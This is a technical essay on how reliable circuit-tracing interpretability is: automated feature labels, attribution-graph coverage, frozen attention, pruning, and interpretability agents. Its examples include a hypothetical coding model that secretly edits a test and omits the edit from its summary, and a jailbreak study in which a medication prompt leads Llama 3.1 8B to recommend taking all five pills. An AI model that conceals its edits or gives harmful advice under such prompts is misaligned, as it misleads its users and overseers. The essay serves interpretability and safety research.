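Claude Opus 4.6 condenses each pair of descriptions into a label of one to three words for readers. These labels look more reliable than some of the descriptions behind them. In one list, the input description for the group "Texas Dallas" mentions "hard drinks" and Virginia Beach. The graph for 18 + 24 includes a group called "first operand 86", although neither number is 86. Switching this group off lowered the probability of the right answer more than switching off most other groups did, so the group mattered to the sum, but its label doesn't explain why.

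On the Dallas prompt, several effects matched the labels. Switching off the Dallas and Texas group lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%.

Arora and colleagues then studied a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. In the prompt, a user in a hurry has five pills left and can't remember which to take next. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes recommends taking all five. The researchers traced variants of this prompt, formed 20 groups, and generated 50 answers with each group switched off and 50 with its activity doubled. With no group changed, 28% of answers gave harmful advice.

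Two groups had especially large effects. Doubling one that responded to the word "ridiculous" in the user's complaint raised the rate of harmful advice to 90%. Switching off "pills safety redirect", which responded to the word "pills", raised it to 88%. The second group's effect fits its label, but some other labels that mention caution or safety were misleading.

| Short label | Harmful advice with the group off | Harmful advice with the group doubled |
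|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| cautious medication hedging | 54% | 26% |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| safety refusal trigger | 28% | 66% |

All four labels suggest that the group holds back harmful advice. Yet harmful advice disappeared when the researchers switched off "medication safety deflection", and more than doubled when they amplified "safety refusal trigger". Both changes are much larger than the 10 or 15 points that could easily arise by chance with 50 answers per condition. Amplifying "safety refusal trigger" may have disrupted the model more generally, since 24% of the answers became incoherent. That can't explain the result for "medication safety deflection", because all the answers were coherent with that group off.

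An agent that relied on these labels might report that the model had tried to refuse and failed. The agent studying the coding model could make the same kind of mistake and report that a group made the model cautious when it made the model hide its edit.

### Grouping by label

*ADAG* groups neurons before describing them, so a bad description can't put a neuron in the wrong group the way a bad label can in Patel and colleagues' pipeline. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) also groups features by their behaviour, using how active they are across a set of related prompts. However, *ADAG* needs a set of related prompts for its best results, while Patel and colleagues' pipeline needs only one prompt.

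People may have to group some features by label to make sense of the results. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that individual features were often uninformative even when their labels were correct, but showed meaningful patterns once a language model grouped those with similar labels.

Patel and colleagues' pipeline found the middle step on 97 of 100 capital-city prompts, but this is weaker evidence for its labels than it looks. They counted a success when a group's label contained the name of the state or country, and checked doubtful matches by hand. They already knew what the circuit should look like. Their instructions to GPT-5 mini also suit this task, giving "say California" as an example of a good name and advising it to keep groups for neighbouring states. When they applied the same pipeline to neurons, it placed only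 21.6% of them in groups, compared with 60.2% of transcoder features, and in one example there was no group for the middle step, Vermont.

Addition was a harder test, because the pipeline had to find a mechanism that the prompt doesn't suggest. Earlier work had found that models add by combining an exact calculation of the last digit with a rough estimate of the total. The pipeline produced 1,885 groups for about 200 sums, and a judge model classified only 12 of the groups' descriptions as naming any arithmetic mechanism. Most referred to visible symbols, such as a digit or the plus sign. Yet in a sample of 20 graphs, a language model given a group's description picked out the feature that belonged to the group 87% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Patel and colleagues conclude that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals anything about the computation.

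### From scores to error rates

A correlation of 0.774 means that a straight-line fit from the predictions accounts for about 60% of the variation in the true values, since 0.774² ≈ 0.60. An average correlation of 0.774 is not a 77% chance that a label is right, so it can't be multiplied by the reliability of the other steps. The same average could come from eight descriptions that are all slightly wrong, or from six excellent ones and two useless ones. Turning scores into an error rate requires deciding what counts as a wrong label, which depends on the claim that the label supports. For example, the narrow "buffer" label is fine for a prompt about chemical buffers but wrong for one about Buffy.

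Percentages from detection and fuzzing are also hard to use. In the main experiments of Paulo and colleagues, the typical label scored about 0.75 on both, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. The judge was therefore right about three quarters of the passages, which doesn't mean that three quarters of the labels were right. Half of the test passages activated the feature, whereas most features are active in less than 0.1% of ordinary text. Suppose a judge with a certain label accepts 90% of the passages that activate the feature and 5% of those that don't. On a balanced test the label scores 92.5%, even though it is far too broad. In a million ordinary passages, 1,000 of which activate the feature, the judge would accept 900 of those and 49,950 others, so fewer than 2% of the passages it accepted would activate the feature.

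Patel and colleagues report a score that is closer to an error rate. Given a feature's activating passages and output tokens, a language model picked the right label from ten candidates 79.9% of the time. But some of the failures may be harmless mix-ups between nearly identical labels, and a vague label can be picked correctly if the other nine are clearly wrong.

Even if we knew the true error rate for labels, we couldn't find the error rate for a whole account by multiplication alone, because labels in the same graph may share mistakes and a group of features can still be interpreted correctly when one label is wrong. Suppose an account uses ten labels, and each has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. If any wrong label spoils the account, labelling errors spoil 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% of accounts. If each wrong label has a 50% chance of spoiling the account, the figure falls to 1 − 0.9¹⁰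 ≈ 65%, and with a 10% chance it falls to 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%. Nobody seems to have measured how often a wrong label spoils an account.

### Measuring the effect of a wrong label

Researchers could measure the effect of label errors by running the same pipeline several times on each graph and changing only the labels. One run would use the machine's labels, another would use labels that experts had corrected with evidence from inputs and outputs, and a third would replace one influential label with a plausible wrong one. Repeating a run with the same labels would show how much the pipeline's explanations vary by chance. Researchers would compare the explanations' predictions rather than their wording.

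A further run should shuffle the labels among the features. If the pipeline still found a Texas group for the Dallas prompt, it could be because the label "Texas" was still somewhere in the graph, so researchers should also try labels from the graph of an unrelated prompt. If a Texas group appeared even then, the language model would have inferred it from the prompt, and the 97 successes would be weak evidence of label accuracy. Repeating all 100 prompts would cost around five dollars, at about five cents a graph.

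The corrected labels could come from people or from agents that test their own labels. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), for example, looks for cases that a label doesn't fit and then revises the label. The jailbreak would be a good place to start, because Arora and colleagues have already measured how each of the 20 groups affects the model's advice. A language model could write one account of the jailbreak using the original labels and another using labels that match the measured effects. If only the first account described the jailbroken model as having tried to refuse, a labelling error would have changed a conclusion about what that model was trying to do.

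## How much of the model's computation does an attribution graph capture?

Even if every label were right, an explanation could cover only the activity in the graph. In published examples with cross-layer transcoders, researchers could trace about 60 to 80% of the influence on the output back to the prompt through features alone. This range does not include the losses from frozen attention and pruning, or any difference between the local replacement model and the original.

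### Reconstruction error

Researchers usually report a transcoder's reconstruction error as a share of the variation in the true MLP output. With their largest dictionaries, Ameisen and colleagues measured an average error across layers of 11.5% for the 18-layer research model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Haiku's error was nearly twice as large even though its dictionary had three times as many features.

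Both figures assume that every layer receives the original model's activity, but in the full replacement model errors carry over from layer to layer. Let e(ℓ) be the error in the residual stream after layer ℓ, as a share of the stream's size. Suppose that each layer multiplies the existing error by g and adds a new error r:

e(ℓ) = g · e(ℓ − 1) + r.

If each layer adds a new error of r = 1% and multiplies the error it receives by g, the error after 17 layers is 8% for g = 0.9, 17% for g = 1, and 41% for g = 1.1. The new error per layer alone therefore can't predict how well the whole replacement model will do.

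Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the error of each layer separately from the error of the whole model. They compared transcoders with simplified MLPs in which only some of the original neurons stay active. The reconstruction errors were similar, but the model with transcoders made predictions much further from the original model's. Training may explain part of the gap, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained corrections for the simplified MLPs to match the original model's predictions as well as its MLP outputs.

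The most direct test is to run the full replacement model without adding back any errors and compare its most likely next token with the original model's. In this test, the largest replacement model for the 18-layer model matched the original on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues drew the prompts from a public collection of text and kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude "boring" tokens, which almost any copy would get right.

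On unfiltered text, the match rate would probably be much higher. For example, if 80% of tokens were easy and the replacement model matched 99% of those but only half of the rest, it would match 89% overall. The test is also strict because one bad error anywhere in the computation can change the final token.

*DifFRACT* (2026) applies a similar test to an image generator. It reports that the model still produced qualitatively the same images with all 32 MLPs replaced at once and no corrections. Matching images qualitatively is a looser standard than matching the next token exactly.

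### Error nodes and the two coverage scores

Attribution graphs keep errors from compounding by adding them back as error nodes. A path traced backward ends if it reaches an error node, but an analyst can often still follow the main path when these nodes are small and scattered.

Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could see that features related to refusal were active but couldn't trace what had activated them. They think the transcoder performed poorly because the prompt was so unlike typical text. Attempts to get around a model's training often look unusual, so graphs may be least complete on some of the prompts that safety researchers most want to explain.

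Two scores summarise how much of a graph comes from error nodes. Completeness is the share of each node's input that comes from features or prompt tokens, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output entirely through features. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) gives similar definitions.

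The invented Dallas graph can illustrate both scores. "Austin" gets 60% of its input from the "Texas" feature, 30% from "capital" and 10% from "Dallas". "Texas" gets 80% from "Dallas", 4% from "capital" and 16% from an error node. Suppose also that the "Dallas" and "capital" features each get 90% of their input from their own word in the prompt and 10% from error nodes.

| Node | Influence on the output | Share of input not from error nodes | Influence × share |
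|---|---|---|---|
| Austin (the output) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Texas | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.504 |
| Dallas | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.522 |
| capital | 0.324 | 0.90 | 0.292 |
| Total | 2.504 | | 2.318 |

Completeness is 2.318 / 2.504 ≈ 0.93. For the replacement score, we follow the influence back to the prompt. The share of the input to "Texas" that comes from the prompt through features alone is (0.80 + 0.04) × 0.9 = 0.756. For "Austin" it is

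0.6 × 0.756 + (0.3 + 0.1) × 0.9 ≈ 0.81.

The replacement score is lower because a path with an error node anywhere along it does not count toward the score. The replacement score therefore resembles the reliability of a whole chain of steps, while completeness resembles that of a single step.

Figures from the 18-layer model fit this comparison well. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the graph from the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was 0.78, but the replacement score was only 0.37. On the Copenhagen prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. If these lengths also held for the "telephone" prompt, the product rule would predict replacement scores of 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60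 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40.

The cross-layer transcoder therefore seems to score higher mainly because its paths are shorter. Shorter paths are an advantage only if the original model's computation is equally short, which the Copenhagen example put in doubt.

Neither score is the probability that an account is right. Both scores use absolute values, which can understate an error node's importance. Suppose features contribute +5 and −4.6 to an output, and an error node contributes +0.6. The error node supplies only 6% of the total absolute influence, but without it the output would fall from 1.0 to 0.4.

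### Why the published figures are hard to compare

Results from 2026 look much better than the 50% match. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit et al., 2026) introduces open-source software for training cross-layer transcoders and reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao et al., 2026) reports that a replacement model for Qwen-3 0.6B chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time.

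| Figure | Model | What it measures | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (Ameisen and colleagues) | 18-layer research model | Same next token, with no errors added back | Varied text; only tokens predicted correctly with under 80% confidence |
| 0.61 (Ameisen and colleagues) | 18-layer research model | Replacement score | One prompt |
| About 0.8 (Draye and colleagues) | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | Replacement score | Not stated with the figure |
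| 98.7% (Mao and colleagues) | Qwen-3 0.6B | Same next token; unclear whether errors were added back | Memory tasks, one fixed position in each prompt |

The replacement score divides up influence in a graph whose output is correct by construction, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that the replacement model would choose the same token 80% of the time. The 50% figure, in contrast, comes from a model that had to produce the output without help. Draye and colleagues report that their transcoders explained 70 to 80% of the variation in MLP outputs. This leaves a reconstruction error of 20 to 30%, about twice that of the 18-layer model's transcoder, even though their replacement score was higher. They also tried training directly for a higher replacement score, but the results were unstable and noisy.

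Replacement scores from different studies may not be comparable. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* found that both scores rose with conversation length but did not determine why. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) counts only influence from features that its pipeline has grouped, so leaving a feature ungrouped lowers the scores.

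Like the 50%, the 98.7% is a rate of next-token matches, but on a much easier test. Mao and colleagues study a system that uses a language model to store facts about a user, update them and answer questions from them. They used 50 prompts for each of these three stages, so 98.7% is 148 matches out of 150. Each prompt ended with the opening of a fixed data format, and the model had to supply the next word. In the updating stage, the instructions allowed only four answers: add, update, delete or none.

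Any match rate needs a baseline, because models often agree on easy tokens. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compares a reasoning model with the ordinary model it was trained from. The two chose the same next token about 61% of the time before the researchers added any transcoders.

Mao and colleagues also do not say whether they added the reconstruction errors back for this test. If they did, the match was almost guaranteed. The original and the replacement gave nearly identical probabilities, and rounding in the low-precision arithmetic they used might explain the two mismatches. This matters because Mao and colleagues cite the 98.7% to rule out poor transcoders as the reason they found no circuits for some tasks in this model.

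### Frozen attention

Neither score accounts for what the graph leaves out because attention is frozen. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph shows that information from the earlier "Sally" reached the end of the prompt. It doesn't show the interesting part of the computation, which is that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it.

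A multiple-choice question produced a similar gap. Asked whether the Second World War ended in 1776, 1945 or 1865, Haiku correctly chose B. The graph traced the answer to features on the tokens following "(B)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers later found three features that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that they mattered, but the researchers could only guess at how these features directed attention. They say that in many cases frozen attention made their graphs "essentially useless".

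For the coding model, this could be the difference between concealment and oversight. It may have left the edit out of its summary because it expected the user to object, or because it never attended to the lines it had edited. If it never attended to them, information about the edit didn't reach the summary, so a graph traced back from the summary would have no path for it. An agent might then build its explanation from whatever features were active, and the missing path would not lower the replacement score.

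The usual interventions could also miss this error. Ameisen and colleagues hold attention at its original values in their perturbation experiments, which therefore can't show how a feature affects the output by changing where the model attends.

The memory study may contain an example. In Qwen-3 0.6B, Mao and colleagues switched off the ten features that recurred most in the circuits for answering from stored facts. The effect on the model's answer differed by only about one percentage point from the effect of switching off random features, even though they had traced only cases in which the model succeeded. They conclude that these circuits become detectable only in the 4B model, and note that "no detectable signal" refers to the MLP pathway alone. Attention can copy a fact from the prompt, so the small model may have used a route that the graphs leave out. The small model's features were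 also spread over ten layers, so the ten they switched off may not have included the relevant ones.

Explaining attention is harder than tracing MLPs because each attention score depends on two positions at once. Before normalisation, the score that an attention head gives to position j when the model is working at position i has the form

score(i, j) = x(i)ᵀ · M · x(j),

where x(i) and x(j) are the activations at the two positions and M is a matrix of learned weights. If each position has 100 active features, the score is a sum over up to 10,000 pairs of features, and a model has many heads and many pairs of positions. The reason for attending to a word may also be spread over several heads.

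Researchers have since tried several ways to make this manageable. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) is one of a growing number of papers that divide the attention score into interactions between features. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains a model further so that it attends to fewer positions. Accounting for 90% of the attribution between features took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions in the resulting model than in ordinary GPT-2. However, the simpler explanation describes the retrained model and may not apply to the original. These methods are not yet routine in circuit tracing. CLT-Forge still freezes attention, and Draye and colleagues list attention as an important next step.

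### A linear graph is valid only near its prompt

The local replacement model matches the original only on the prompt it was fitted to, because its error terms are specific to that prompt (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026). But an explanation of the model's answer usually also implies how the model would behave on other prompts. If a report states that the model answered "Austin" because of "Dallas", readers will expect a different answer without "Dallas".

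The invented graph shows how such a prediction can fail. "Dallas" contributes 2.0 of the 2.5 units of input to "Texas", whose threshold is 1. "Texas" contributes 3.0 to the score for "Austin". If the edges held for large changes, removing "Dallas" would reduce the contribution of "Texas" by 80%, or 2.4. But the remaining input of 0.5 is below the threshold, so "Texas" switches off and its contribution falls by the full 3.0.

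The local replacement model can reproduce this threshold effect, but it can't reproduce shifts in attention or in the original model's normalisation factors. The graph also has no nodes for features that would become active only after the change. In Haiku, for instance, features for a known person suppress "can't answer" features. Ameisen and colleagues found these inactive features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

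The test of mechanistic faithfulness compared how the same change affected every later layer of the local replacement model and the original model. One version altered an earlier feature, and others added a feature's encoder vector or a random direction to the residual stream. The effect in each model was its activity with the change minus its activity without it.

One layer after the change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared difference of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalised squared difference of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the effects in the models seem to differ mostly in direction. Over further layers, the direction became gradually less accurate, while errors in the size of the effect could become catastrophic. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation causes the errors in size.

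Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activity better but predicted effects less accurately, slightly so for direction and more so for size. Separate transcoders for each layer gave broadly similar results for direction. Their errors in size were smaller one layer after the change but grew somewhat faster in the largest models.

Ameisen and colleagues got a more encouraging result from a narrower test. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in the graph in turn and recorded the effect on later features in the original model. The size of the effect had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph, so influence was a fairly good guide to which features matter to which others. Because influence is calculated from absolute values, it can be a good guide even if the graph gets the exact size of an effect, or even its sign, wrong.

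Other experiments suggest that part of the mechanism lies outside the features. To change Haiku's answer, the researchers often had to set features to negative multiples of their original activations, because zeroing them was not enough. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism, even when the graph correctly describes what the features do.

### Training for the same internal steps

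*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests whether a dictionary with low reconstruction error recovers the model's own steps, using a model in which researchers know the true vectors that the MLP writes. A transcoder reproduced the MLP's output with only 1% error, but its learned vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones. The average for a sparse autoencoder was 0.465.

One response is to train the replacement to work together with the original. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* trains adapters, which are small transcoders that convert one model's MLPs into another's. The training rewards matching the final output and adds a "bridging" loss intended to keep the internal activity faithful. The paper tests this with mixed models, which combine some layers that have adapters with some layers of the target model. Without the bridging loss, the internal activity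 was still similar by squared error, but the mixed models' predictions were much worse. This suggests that later layers can be sensitive to small differences in activations.

A more radical approach drops the transcoder. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide the model's own weights into parts. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices,

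W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

and add a remainder so that the total equals W exactly. On each input, the method estimates which parts the model needs, and training keeps that number small. It should then be possible to remove any combination of the other parts, wholly or partly, without changing the output. Since there are too many combinations to test, the method searches during training for the ones that do the most damage.

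This is much harder than matching the output once. If an apparently unnecessary part compensates for another, some combination of removals should reveal it. The method also applies to attention, where Bushnaq and colleagues found parts with interpretable roles spread over several heads. They report a better balance between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders achieved, and less feature splitting. They also used the parts to manually edit how the model predicts emotions.

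So far they have applied the method only to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, far smaller than the models whose goals would worry a developer. They describe their attribution graphs as a way to study particular behaviours and acknowledge that explaining a graph is not the same as explaining the computation. Their results make it plausible that researchers can train directly for mechanistic faithfulness, but don't yet make it plausible at the scale of Haiku.

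### Pruning

Even an accurate graph loses information when researchers prune it. Ameisen and colleagues say that pruning with their default settings cuts the number of nodes tenfold but reduces the behaviour explained by only 20%. They calculate this loss within the graph by counting pruned nodes as errors. They don't run a model without the pruned features to check whether it still gives the same answer.

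For a prompt in which the model completes the acronym of an "International Advanced Security Group", they published results for four settings.

| Share of influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 makes it far easier to read but raises the unexplained share from 13% to 30%. Some pipelines also discard features before this stage. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* traces only the 7,500 most influential features, partly to save memory, and Mao and colleagues keep 4,096.

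The diagram in the final account is smaller still. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour their diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out necessary but "boring" features, such as those that identify a prompt as a maths problem. Leaving these out is reasonable for a reader who wants to know what is distinctive about a computation, but it means that a high completeness score for the graph doesn't apply to the account.

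### Agreement between pruning thresholds

Since the thresholds are arbitrary, one check is to try several and trust the edges that always appear. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) prunes one attribution graph in several ways and scores each edge by the share of pruned graphs that contain it. The edges found in every pruned graph form a "consensus" circuit. Three settings gave the following results for one prompt that Parekh describes in detail.

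| Graph | Nodes kept / edges kept, by share of influence | Edges | Influence retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 60% / 95% | 625 | 0.78 |
| Middle | 80% / 98% | 6,917 | 0.88 |
| Largest | 90% / 99% | 25,478 | 0.93 |
| Consensus of all three | – | 625 | 0.78 |

The consensus, which consists of the edges found in all three graphs, has exactly as many edges as the smallest graph and retains exactly as much influence. We would expect this if the graphs were nested, with each larger graph containing all the edges of the smaller ones, because the edges common to all three would then be those of the smallest. Pruning works down a list ranked by influence, so a more generous threshold mostly keeps the same items and adds others. Parekh emphasises that the consensus is about 40 times smaller than the largest graph but retains most of its influence, which is equally true of the smallest graph.

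The reported overlaps confirm that the three graphs are nested. Parekh measures the overlap of two graphs as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. For nested graphs, this is just the ratio of their sizes: 625 / 25,478 ≈ 0.025, 625 / 6,917 ≈ 0.09, and 6,917 / 25,478 ≈ 0.27. These ratios match the range of 0.025 to 0.27 and the average of 0.13 that Parekh reports. Removing the smallest graph also raised the consensus to 6,917 edges, the size of the middle graph, while removing either of the others changed nothing. Parekh takes the low overlap as a sign that the graphs disagree and the consensus is therefore informative.

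Agreement among these three graphs is therefore not independent confirmation. One of Parekh's checks required the consensus to retain at least as much influence as the weakest single graph. The consensus passed on all 20 prompts, but it can't fail this check if it is the smallest graph. It also retained more influence than the 625 strongest edges of the largest graph (0.78 compared with 0.73), but this is a result about the smallest graph, not about agreement among the three.

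A larger comparison with 25 settings is more informative. It included the setting that gave 625 edges, so the consensus would again have had 625 edges if the graphs were fully nested. It had only 180, which retained 0.72 of the influence. The pruning algorithm recalculates edge scores after it removes nodes, which probably changed the ranking enough to exclude the other 445. The remaining 180 edges are less sensitive to the choice of threshold, but all 25 graphs still share the same transcoder, frozen attention patterns and error nodes.

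Parekh also tested the consensus in the original models. He set a random half of the activations to zero, then restored the true values at the layers and positions of the consensus nodes. On 18 of 20 prompts, this raised the right token's score more than restoring random places did (p = 0.0004). When he replaced the activations with those from another prompt instead of zeros, the consensus did better on only 12 of 20 prompts (p = 0.50), though the average improvement was still positive. The first result is evidence that the nodes matter, but it doesn't show that agreement between thresholds helped to find them, because the consensus was the smallest graph.

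The most useful finding for an analyst may be how much a graph's contents depend on the thresholds. In the comparison of three graphs, 6,214 edges outside the consensus carried 45% of the total edge influence, nearly as much as the consensus. An agent that saw only the smallest graph would miss these edges.

### Whether the missing part matters

The share of influence that a graph omits doesn't determine whether an account based on it is correct, because an omitted 40% may not matter and an omitted 5% may include the deciding factor. Even a better average score therefore wouldn't show whether the report on the coding model missed something decisive. The first check should be how much of the input to each node named in the report the graph explains. If the feature for "the user would object" gets 70% of its input from error nodes, the graph may support the claim that this feature affected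 the summary, but not a claim about what activated it. The agent could calculate this share from the unpruned graph with very little extra computation.

The agent could also repeat its analysis at several pruning thresholds and compare the conclusions instead of the edges. Suppose a path through features for keeping summaries short appears only in the larger graphs. If seeing that path changes the agent's explanation from concealment to brevity, then pruning has affected the conclusion. Discarding a thousand edges would be harmless for this purpose if the explanation stayed the same.

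A more decisive experiment would need a second prompt that differs only in the relevant respect. Suppose the user says in advance that editing the test is fine, and the model now mentions the edit. Researchers could split the MLP outputs on both prompts into the part that the features reconstruct and the remainder. They would then run the original model on the first prompt and copy in one of these parts at a time from the second.

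| Copied from the second prompt | What it would mean if the model then mentioned the edit |
|---|---|
| The part that features reconstruct | The features carry information that affects the decision |
| The remainder | The graph omits activity that affects the decision |
| The attention patterns | Where the model attends affects the decision, and the graph doesn't explain why |

The two prompts would have to line up word for word, and copying in unrelated activity of the same size would show whether the change came only from disrupting the model. If only the first copy had an effect, the omitted part would probably be background detail for this question. If copying the remainder or the attention patterns changed the answer, the agent's account would be incomplete, however high its scores were. The decision might also depend on a combination, in which case no single copy would be enough.

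Researchers could use models with known circuits to test whether replacement scores generally predict how accurate an explanation is. They could gradually damage a good transcoder, lowering the replacement score from 0.95 to 0.4, and have the same agent explain the model each time. If the explanations stayed accurate until the score fell below, say, 0.6, developers would have some reason to trust explanations with scores above that level. If accuracy hardly depended on the score, a score such as 0.8 would be little help in deciding whether to believe a particular explanation.

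## Do interpretability agents correct earlier errors or add to them?

An interpretability agent can run experiments on the original model, so it has a chance to discover that a label or a graph is wrong. It can also misread a good graph, or write a confident account of a doubtful one. Suppose that a share e of the claims an agent receives are wrong, and that the agent corrects a share c of the wrong ones and spoils a share d of the right ones. The share of wrong claims when it finishes is

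e(1 − c) + (1 − e)d.

If 20% of labels are wrong, and an agent corrects 30% of those but introduces errors into 10% of the correct labels, 22% will be wrong when it finishes. To reduce the number of errors, it would have to correct wrong labels at more than four times the rate at which it makes correct ones wrong. If only 5% of labels are wrong at the start, it would have to do so at more than 19 times that rate, so careful work at the earlier steps makes it harder for an agent to improve on them. Nobody seems to have measured both rates for circuit analysis, though researchers have measured how well agents work when their inputs are correct and how agents treat evidence that contradicts them.

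### The loop and its weak points

Most agents repeatedly gather observations about a component, propose a hypothesis about its role, run an experiment, and keep or revise the hypothesis. They write their report after studying the last component. For example, an agent studying the coding model might observe that a feature labelled "the user would object" is active just before the summary, and propose that the model is hiding the edit. To test this, the agent suppresses the feature. It sees the summary change and writes its report.

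A plausible story can replace evidence at several points in this loop. The agent might choose a test that would succeed even if the hypothesis were false. If its code crashes, it might keep the hypothesis without testing it. It might repeat a published explanation of a similar circuit from memory. When its findings about two components conflict, it might word the account in a way that hides the conflict. The report could read equally well in all these cases, and its coherence is weak evidence that it is correct because many wrong accounts are also coherent.

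### Tests that a wrong hypothesis would pass

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models choose confirming tests, using an adapted version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. The player sees three numbers, such as 2-4-6, and has to discover the hidden rule they follow by proposing other triples and hearing whether each one fits. A player who suspects "even numbers going up by two" might try 8-10-12, but that triple also fits "any increasing numbers". Trying 1-2-3 would tell the two rules apart because it fits only the second.

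The researchers counted how many of a model's tests contradicted its current guess and how many agreed with it. Qwen3-32B, reasoning before it answered, proposed about one contradicting test for every seven that agreed, and found the rule in 41% of games. When told to make each new triple opposite to the last in some respect, it proposed about one contradicting test for every two that agreed, and found the rule in 61%. Across the six models that reasoned before answering, this instruction and a similar one raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only five percentage points, but it had started with the highest success rate and the most balanced tests.

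A confirming test, which tries an example that fits the guess, can refute the guess if the true rule is narrower. Jhaveri and colleagues mostly used broad rules, but a feature can be narrower or broader than its label, so an agent checking a label needs to test both examples that fit the label and examples that don't.

A label from an earlier step gives the agent a hypothesis before it has seen any evidence. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tests a similar situation, in which agents receive a hypothesis before they search for information. On the paper's measure of confirmation bias, the hypothesis had an effect of about 42 points on GPT-5.6 Sol and almost none on Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Opus 5. However, the order of the search results had an effect of 26 points on Opus 5. Whether a wrong label misleads an agent may therefore depend a good deal on the model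 it uses.

Agents in other sciences often fail to respond to the evidence they collect. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) analyses more than 25,000 runs in eight domains. Agents ignored evidence in 68% of the records and revised a belief because of a refutation in 26%. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a protocol that ties every change of belief to specific evidence. An ordinary planning agent in the same study moved from hypotheses to tests to evidence and then to more hypotheses, without ever stating a belief and updating it.

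### An agent on circuits with known answers

The most detailed test of a circuit-analysis agent comes from *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* by Khan, Kohli and colleagues. The paper tests an agent called HyVE ("hypothesize, validate, explain") on 84 circuits that come from short programs for tasks such as counting, sorting and detecting spam keywords. Other researchers had converted each program into a transformer, then trained a more natural network to carry out the same steps with corresponding components, so the role of each of the 163 components in these circuits is known. The circuits have two components on average and ten at most.

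HyVE receives the circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. For each component, it writes and runs code to observe what the component does, then proposes a hypothesis. It then writes a plan that specifies which results would support or refute the hypothesis, and intervenes on the component. If the result refutes the hypothesis, HyVE tries again with that failure in its prompt. After three rounds without success, it keeps its latest hypothesis as a tentative explanation and moves on.

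One circuit computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. HyVE, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, found that the circuit's first component gave nearly identical outputs for other letters but a very different one for x. It proposed that the component detects x, and tested this by swapping the component's output for x with its output for another letter. The model's answer changed almost exactly as if the letter itself had changed.

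The second component is an attention head that attends equally to all positions so far and averages their values. In one run, the agent wrote that the head attends preferentially to the x positions. This can't be right, because the head's output would then be higher than the true fraction of x tokens. With one x among four tokens, equal attention gives 1/4, but giving the x twice the weight of each other token would give 2/5. The agent planned to test its description by replacing the head's output with an average value and seeing how the answer changed. That test can show that the head matters, but not whether it attends equally to all positions or preferentially to the x positions.

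| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis follows from the observations (0 to 2) | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.41 |
| Plan really tests the hypothesis (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Code runs without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Type of component correct | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Description of component (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
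| Whole task correct | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |

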